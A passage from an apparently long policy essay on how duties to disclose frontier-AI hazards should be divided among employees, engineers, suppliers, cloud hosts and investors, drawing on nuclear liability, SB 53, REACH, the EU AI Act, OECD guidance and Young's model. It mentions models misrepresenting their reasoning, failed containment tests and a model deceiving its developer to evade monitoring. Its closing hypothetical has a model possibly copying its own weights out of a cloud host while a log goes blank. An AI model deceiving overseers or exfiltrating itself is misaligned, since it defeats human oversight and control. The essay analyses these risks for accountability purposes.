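The sources were anonymous, and "many" is imprecise. But people have said similar things under their own names. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic had also delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

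Anthropic is right that a model can be a hazard before release, and this makes employees' knowledge more important. Outside researchers can examine a model once it is released, but until then only staff and a few invited testers can. If those people say nothing, outsiders may not know what to ask.

What each employee should do depends on her job and on how specific her knowledge is. If the junior engineer has only a general doubt, she has little to disclose, because such doubts are already public. She should still pass on anything alarming she sees, but it would be too much to expect her to resign over tests she has only heard rumours about. The evaluator may know exactly how a containment test failed. She should record the failure, make sure someone who can act on it has read the record, and check that D's public statements are consistent with it. If they aren't and D won't correct them,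 she should go to a regulator.

The lead researcher can refuse to design the next training run until D has better safeguards, and she would be harder to replace than the junior engineer. The executive has the least excuse, because she can vote against releasing a model if she doubts that it is safe to release, and can try to stop people using it inside the company if she thinks it is unsafe even there.

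It is unclear how widely executives share these doubts. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, but Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both could be true at different companies. Executives may also be worried but continue because they fear rivals who are less careful. In that case, they could defend their judgement in public, but they couldn't claim to be unaware of the risks.

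Employees who conclude that their company is acting wrongly also have to decide whether to stay. According to sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Coxon's resignation largely motivated talks between senators on a bipartisan safety bill. But someone who leaves can no longer see new test results. Hubinger and Marks criticised the industry and kept their access, which may be more useful as long as their employer tolerates the criticism. Acting together also lowers the risk for each person, because a company can replace one troublesome researcher much more easily than 1,300.

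### When Claude writes the code

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

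An engineer's responsibility doesn't shrink in proportion to the code she writes herself, because lines of code are as poor a measure of responsibility as tokens of training data. Someone who tells Claude what a program must do, and decides whether to accept the result, is making the decisions that matter most under the test of control. A junior engineer who once wrote a single function to a colleague's design might now direct the building of a whole training system. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, she has moved from taking a plan to making one, so her share of responsibility has gone up.

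Reviewing is more complicated because she may control more while understanding less. Suppose she contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and now contributes 45 times as many. Reading all 4,500 lines in an eight-hour day would give her about six seconds for each. She could run automated tests or ask another model to check the code, but those methods can miss problems too. Claude's explanation of the code would also be weak evidence if, like the models Mills's sources described, it sometimes misrepresented its reasoning.

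Her approval of code should therefore make her responsible for its flaws only to the extent that she had the opportunity to find them and reject the code. If she had an afternoon to check a short program and didn't bother, she is as responsible for an obvious flaw as if she had written it. If D gave her ten minutes to approve thousands of lines, she has a good excuse for missing a subtle flaw, though she should tell her manager that she can't review code properly at that speed.

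The excuse doesn't make Claude responsible. Nobody can make Claude compensate a victim, and blaming the computer is one of the barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified. Hidden flaws are also at least partly foreseeable, since Anthropic warned of them in its prospectus. The executive who decides how much AI-written code the company will accept, and how much time people get to check it, is responsible for the flaws those decisions make likely.

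## Ways to divide the duty to disclose

A developer's executives can decide who tests a model, reads the results and writes the public warning. Nobody has that authority over the developer's suppliers and investors, so a law, a contract or a shared standard must divide the work among them. Existing laws and standards do this in three main ways: they hold one firm responsible for everything, require each firm to tell the next what it knows, or match each firm's duty to how closely it was involved. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed a fourth way, in which everyone connected to a problem shares responsibility for fixing it.

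### One operator answers for everything

Under the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty, someone harmed by an accident at a nuclear power station in western Europe can normally claim only from the plant's operator. They have to prove that the accident caused the damage, but not that the operator was careless. Even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, the supplier owes the victims nothing. The operator can recover money from the supplier only if their contract expressly allows it, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022).

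The treaty also avoids arguments about who created the hazard by defining the operator as whoever a public authority has named or recognised as such. If fuel has passed through several plants and causes damage at the latest one, the operators of the earlier plants are not liable. While fuel is in transit, one operator can take over responsibility from another by written contract. So one company is usually responsible, and anyone can find out in advance which one. Each country must set the operator's liability at no less than €700 million per accident, although it can choose a lower figure for less dangerous sites.

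In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has a similar effect. People can still sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance covers anyone found liable, so the supplier rarely pays. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which proposes nuclear power as a model for regulating frontier AI, explains that the Act caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. After a serious accident, the owners of other reactors also have to contribute, which gives them a reason to care about one another's safety.

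These rules determine who pays, but a disclosure law could have the same structure. D would have to investigate its model and warn the public, and its suppliers would have only the duties in their contracts with D. The great advantage is that the public would know whom to ask, and D couldn't reply that the cloud company should have spoken first.

The structure is riskier for disclosure than for compensation, because money is easier to replace than information. If an operator goes bankrupt, an insurer or a government can pay the victims instead. But if D conceals a test result, a supplier that knows about it has no duty to disclose it, and its contract may forbid it to.

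### India's exception for suppliers

India tried to keep suppliers partly responsible. Its 2010 nuclear liability law let an operator that had compensated victims recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard service had caused the accident, even if their contract didn't provide for this. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes the resulting open-ended liability as a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market. In 2015 the Obama administration tried to address the problem by creating an insurance pool, but the industry still worried about the cost of insurance and the liability it would still face, according to CSIS's *Back in Play*.

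Sharma (2026) reports in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* that India replaced the 2010 law in December 2025 with the SHANTI Act, which also ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power generation. An operator can now recover money from a supplier mainly where their contract provides for it.

India gave up a claim against suppliers because it wanted them to sell it reactors, not because it had concluded that a company selling a defective valve bears no responsibility for the accident. A government that wanted more data centres might make the same bargain with chip makers. But the reactor suppliers feared unlimited liability, and a duty to report a known danger would cost them far less. India's experience is therefore weak evidence against asking AI suppliers to disclose what they know.

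### The developer as the only bearer

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends the nuclear approach for frontier AI. Developers alone would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would be capped and would not require proof of fault, and they would have to carry insurance.

A liability cap can leave victims better off if developers are insured up to the cap, because, as Trout points out, bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay. Suppose D is worth $50 billion and its model causes $150 billion of damage. With unlimited liability and no insurance, the victims get at most $50 billion. With a $200 billion cap and insurance up to that amount, they get all $150 billion. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks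 it would mostly make them do less.

Compulsory insurance would also add a second investigator. Trout expects insurers to model the risks and monitor developers, because there would be too few past catastrophes to base prices on. He also expects them to lobby for stricter rules. Competing insurers tend to leave that work to one another, but these insurers would almost certainly have to pool their capacity to offer cover at all. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. After one company ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

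That oversight was impressive, but the warnings went to directors and officials, and even that was exceptional. An insurer that found a serious danger in D's model might raise the premium and tell nobody else. Insurers would also have to agree on what they were covering. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". That could be much harder to settle than whether a reactor has leaked.

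California's SB 53 applies the single-bearer approach to disclosure. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The person must also have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ calculations for the training. A developer is covered as soon as it starts a large enough training run. Neither an investor nor a cloud company that only rents out the machines is training the model.

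What a developer has to disclose depends on the audience.

- **The public** gets a report on each new model by the time of its release. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish a safety framework, and explain any important change to it within 30 days.
- **California's Office of Emergency Services** gets reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days of their discovery. The larger developers also send it confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months.
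- **The police or another suitable authority** must hear within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the developers. People exposed to a hazard might never learn that an incident involved a model they use, so SB 53 requires less than a creator-level disclosure duty does.

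Anyone, including a cloud company, can report an incident to the same office. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review the others, so a supplier that volunteers a report can't be sure that anyone will act on it.

### Passing information along the chain

REACH, the main European chemical regulation, dates from 2006 and divides the duty to disclose among the firms in a supply chain. Suppose a chemical company sells a hazardous solvent to a paint maker, which sells paint to a furniture factory. Under article 31, the chemical company must give the paint maker a free safety data sheet by the first delivery. The sheet covers the dangers, safe handling and first aid under 16 standard headings. If the company learns of a new danger, it must update the sheet without delay and send it to everyone it has supplied in the past 12 months. The paint maker has the same duties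 to the factory if its paint is hazardous.

Article 32 requires more limited information about some chemicals that don't need a data sheet. Article 33 covers finished goods. If a chair contains more than 0.1% by weight of a substance the EU lists as being of very high concern, the factory must tell the shops it supplies. If a shopper asks, the shop must answer within 45 days.

Companies must also pass information back up the supply chain. Under article 34, a factory that discovers a new hazardous property of the paint must tell the paint maker. If the information concerns the solvent, the paint maker must in turn tell the chemical company.

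No firm has to understand the whole supply chain for this scheme to work. Each firm deals with its neighbours, who can pass a warning on to companies far beyond those the first firm knows. The scheme is therefore well suited to AI supply chains, where firms often know little about companies more than a step or two away.

However, a toxic solvent is already hazardous when it leaves the chemical company, whereas Ash's chips are harmless until D trains something on them. A data sheet from Ash would therefore contain almost no information about the hazard. D has the most important information, which has to go down to businesses that use the model and up to the cloud companies that host it.

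The EU's AI Act contains parts of such a scheme, though the duties run mostly in one direction. Article 25 concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Act's rules for those systems apply, anyone who supplies tools, services or components for one will have to agree in writing with its provider on what information and help the provider needs. Article 53 concerns general-purpose models such as D's.

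| Rule | Who gives information | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| REACH, articles 31 and 32 | Supplier of a chemical | Its business customers |
| REACH, article 33 | Seller of finished goods | Its business customers, and consumers who ask |
| REACH, article 34 | Any firm that learns of a new danger | Its own supplier |
| AI Act, article 25 | Supplier of a part or service for a high-risk system | The system's provider |
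| AI Act, article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Businesses that build on the model, the authorities on request, and the public for a summary of the training data |

Neither article of the AI Act has an equivalent of REACH's article 34. D must explain its model's abilities and limits to a company that builds a product on it, but article 53 doesn't require that company to tell D about a danger it discovers. D doesn't have to warn its cloud provider either. The cloud provider has no duty under these articles to tell D anything unless D's model becomes part of a high-risk system.

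The public gets little information about hazards under either law. A shopper can ask about the chair, but someone who lives beside the furniture factory gets no data sheet because she isn't a customer. Article 53 gives her a summary of what D trained its model on, but she can't learn from it whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. A warning passed from firm to firm also goes no further once one of them withholds it, and in a chain with only one frontier developer, that firm could easily be D.

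### Grading the duty by involvement

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm. It can cause the harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes the same distinction in its standards for multinational companies. In February 2026 it published guidance that applies this distinction to AI, with these examples.

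| Level | The OECD's example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | It trains a model on its users' private data, and the model leaks the data | Stop or prevent the harm, and put right any damage |
| Contributes | It sells software for monitoring workers, without adequate safeguards, to a buyer with a record of illegal union busting | End its contribution, help to put right the damage, and press the buyer to prevent more |
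| Is directly linked | It buys labelled medical images from a firm whose workers suffer from viewing them | Use its influence to make the firm act |

In another OECD example, a university says it wants the same monitoring software for a study but secretly uses it on its own staff. The seller isn't a contributor this time, because it had no reason to expect the misuse. The guidance also excludes trivial contributions. So the middle level depends partly on knowledge and partly on design, much like two of the four tests.

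A company's level of involvement can change. If the buyer of the medical images keeps buying and does nothing for the workers, its link to the harm may become a contribution. A supplier that learns about a danger and carries on as before likewise becomes more responsible over time, which removes one excuse for staying passive.

The OECD's guidance is unusually broad. It covers suppliers of finance, chips, cloud computing, data and code, including companies that contribute to open-source libraries, as well as AI developers and users. It leaves mining and component manufacture to other guidance. Under the guidance, suppliers should find out which of their customers develop AI and roughly what they are building. If a customer looks high-risk, the supplier should ask which serious dangers it has found, what it has done about them and whether that worked. If the answers are poor, the supplier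 can look for outside assessments, but it should keep asking the customer.

Suppliers can put these expectations into contracts, offer longer contracts to careful customers, talk to regulators, or warn that they may stop supplying a developer. Investors can vote against directors, or sell their shares and say publicly why. Huang said Nvidia would have a private conversation with an irresponsible developer, and these options would give it something specific to say.

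The OECD also recommends concentrating on "control points", where a few firms deal with many others, and gives chip manufacturers and foundation models as examples. The advice fits the AI industry well, but a firm that is useful to pressure because so many others depend on it is also hard to stop doing business with. The OECD accepts that ending the relationship may be impossible. In that case, it says the company should record the problem internally, keep monitoring it and reconsider the relationship later.

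Suppliers as well as developers should publish the serious risks they have found, how they ranked them, what they did about them and how they handle incidents. A company that causes or contributes to harm should also tell the people affected, promptly and in a form they can use. Both duties are subject to commercial confidentiality and security. A note adds that companies needn't reveal information that could endanger their competitive position unless investors need it, which gives investors a stronger claim to such information than people the model might injure.

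Grading is fairer than treating a chip maker as either a full creator or a bystander. But each company grades itself, and a cloud provider will prefer to call itself "linked". The guidance is also voluntary. People can complain to a National Contact Point, a government office that tries to mediate and publishes a final statement but can't fine anyone. Saeri and colleagues found that companies disclose few AI risks when disclosure is voluntary.

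OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, welcomed the OECD's decision to apply its method to AI but was disappointed with the resulting guidance. It complained that the guidance doesn't set out the wide range of harms AI can do to people and the environment, and that it ignores repressive governments that might misuse AI. It also thought the OECD should have spelled out where AI laws fall short, particularly in consulting and compensating affected people. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD also complained about the missing harms.

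The OECD deliberately left out a full list of risks so that the guidance wouldn't go out of date, which is reasonable in a field that changes this fast. The guidance does include help with chemical or biological weapons among its examples of high-risk uses. But a supplier choosing its own questions could ask D about electricity and water, get good answers, and never ask whether the model had tried to escape its test environment.

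### Sharing responsibility without sharing blame

Iris Marion Young developed her "social connection model" in a 2006 article and in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death. Her main example was the clothing industry. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt supports, together with millions of others, a system in which workers suffer, even though she hasn't locked anyone in a factory and has usually broken no rule. Young thought it was a mistake to look only for someone to blame, because the system would continue even if the worst factory owner went to prison. She argued that everyone who takes part in the system is responsible for joining with others to change it.

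People don't all have to do the same amount. Young suggested four parameters for deciding what each person should do. They divide AI contributors differently than the four tests do.

- **Power** is the ability to influence the system. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have a great deal of it, even though they don't design Claude.
- **Privilege** means benefiting from the system. An early investor in D has benefited far more than an annotation worker, and can better afford to help.
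- **Interest** means having a stake in change. People exposed to the hazard have the strongest interest in good warnings, so they share responsibility for demanding them.
- **Collective ability** is the capacity to act through an existing group. A cloud trade association can agree on a common way to report incidents much faster than its members could separately.

The model covers people whom the other schemes leave out. Someone whose pension fund owns shares in D has caused almost none of the hazard and knows no secrets, but she can ask the fund's managers to vote for better safety reporting. The model also gives companies responsibilities before an accident, when nobody has yet done anything wrong.

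Critics object that the model is too lenient on the main wrongdoer. If D hides a dangerous test result, it seems perverse to describe D as one participant among many, with a responsibility to help improve disclosure in future. Martha Nussbaum made a related point in her foreword to Young's book. On a purely forward-looking view, someone who doesn't act on a responsibility always has another chance. Nussbaum argued that once enough time has passed, that person has failed, and it is strange not to blame them.

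Young had an answer to the first objection, because she meant her model to supplement ordinary liability, not replace it. D can therefore be guilty of concealment and also share in the wider task. That is a good answer, but another scheme must then define D's guilt. Young's model also works best where no one is in charge, as in the clothing market. A frontier model has an identifiable designer, so her approach is more useful for deciding what investors, suppliers and the public should do than what D owes.

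### One incident under four schemes

Suppose a cloud company, Elm, hosts D's latest training run. At 2 a.m. on Monday, Elm's monitoring shows D's machines sending a lot of encrypted data to an address D has never used. Part of the activity log has gone blank. Elm can't see D's code or data, as is normal for a cloud provider. The cause could be a badly configured backup, a thief, or the model trying to copy itself. Elm calls D's night engineer, who says it is a harmless test but offers no evidence.

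There may be very little time. If the model's weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries ten gigabits a second, transferring out a complete copy could take about 27 minutes.

| Scheme | What Elm must do | What D must do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bearer, as in SB 53 | Nothing, though it may report to the state | Tell the state, if this is a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
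| Information along the chain, if REACH's rules covered AI | Tell D | Tell Elm, and businesses that use the model, about any new danger | Without delay, at least for warnings to customers |
| Graded involvement, as in the OECD guidance | Question D, press it to act, and consider going to regulators | Stop the harm and tell the people affected | Promptly for the people affected, but with no fixed deadline |
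| Young's shared responsibility | Work with others on better ways to report incidents | The same, besides anything it owes under other rules | No deadline |

Under SB 53, D might not have to report anything. The theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. A model's deception of D to evade D's monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. So if D insists that this was a test, the state may learn of the transfer only if Elm reports it voluntarily.

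D's duties in Europe could be stricter. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice under the Act gives providers five days to file a first report on a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself. But these duties also fall on D and not on Elm.

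The chain scheme requires Elm to tell D first, which is sensible because most alarms are probably innocent. If Elm has 50 alarms like this a year and D can explain 45 of them within an hour, the authorities have to examine five cases instead of 50. But on this Monday Elm has already told D, D's answer was useless, and the chain scheme gives Elm nobody else to tell.

The OECD's scheme places more demands on Elm as the week goes on. On Monday, Elm is at most linked to whatever is happening. By Thursday, the transfers have resumed and D still hasn't produced any evidence. If Elm keeps the machines running and stops asking questions, it may have become a contributor, and should then be ready to suspend the service and inform anyone affected. It needn't wait for an injury, because the guidance also covers potential harm. The scheme describes well how Elm's responsibility grows, but the copy took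 only 27 minutes, so suspending the service on Thursday would be three days too late to stop it.

Young's scheme is no help during an emergency, but it would have been useful a year earlier, when the cloud companies, developers and governments could have agreed on a number to call and what to report.

These schemes are compatible, and a workable rule would take something from each. D would keep the whole duty to investigate its model and warn the public. Elm would have to call D at once and, if D offered no evidence within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, call a named authority. If lives seemed to be in danger, Elm would call the authority without waiting. The law would override any confidentiality clause that forbade these calls, and the authority would have to read the report. Young's approach would help get the system built in advance.

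Elm could report everything it knows: the time, the address, the amount of data, the gap in the log and D's reply. It wouldn't need to work out whether it had seen a backup, a thief or a runaway model. Reporting to an authority rather than a newspaper would also protect D from a supplier with mixed motives. Google, for example, hosts Anthropic's work and competes with it, so a public accusation from Google could damage Anthropic even if the alarm turned out to be false.

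Disclosure alone doesn't stop the transfer. Elm's contract should therefore let it cut a suspicious connection while D investigates, as long as it restores service quickly if the explanation is innocent. If the data got out through a flaw in security Elm designed, Elm has a creator's duty and can't wait 24 hours for D's explanation.
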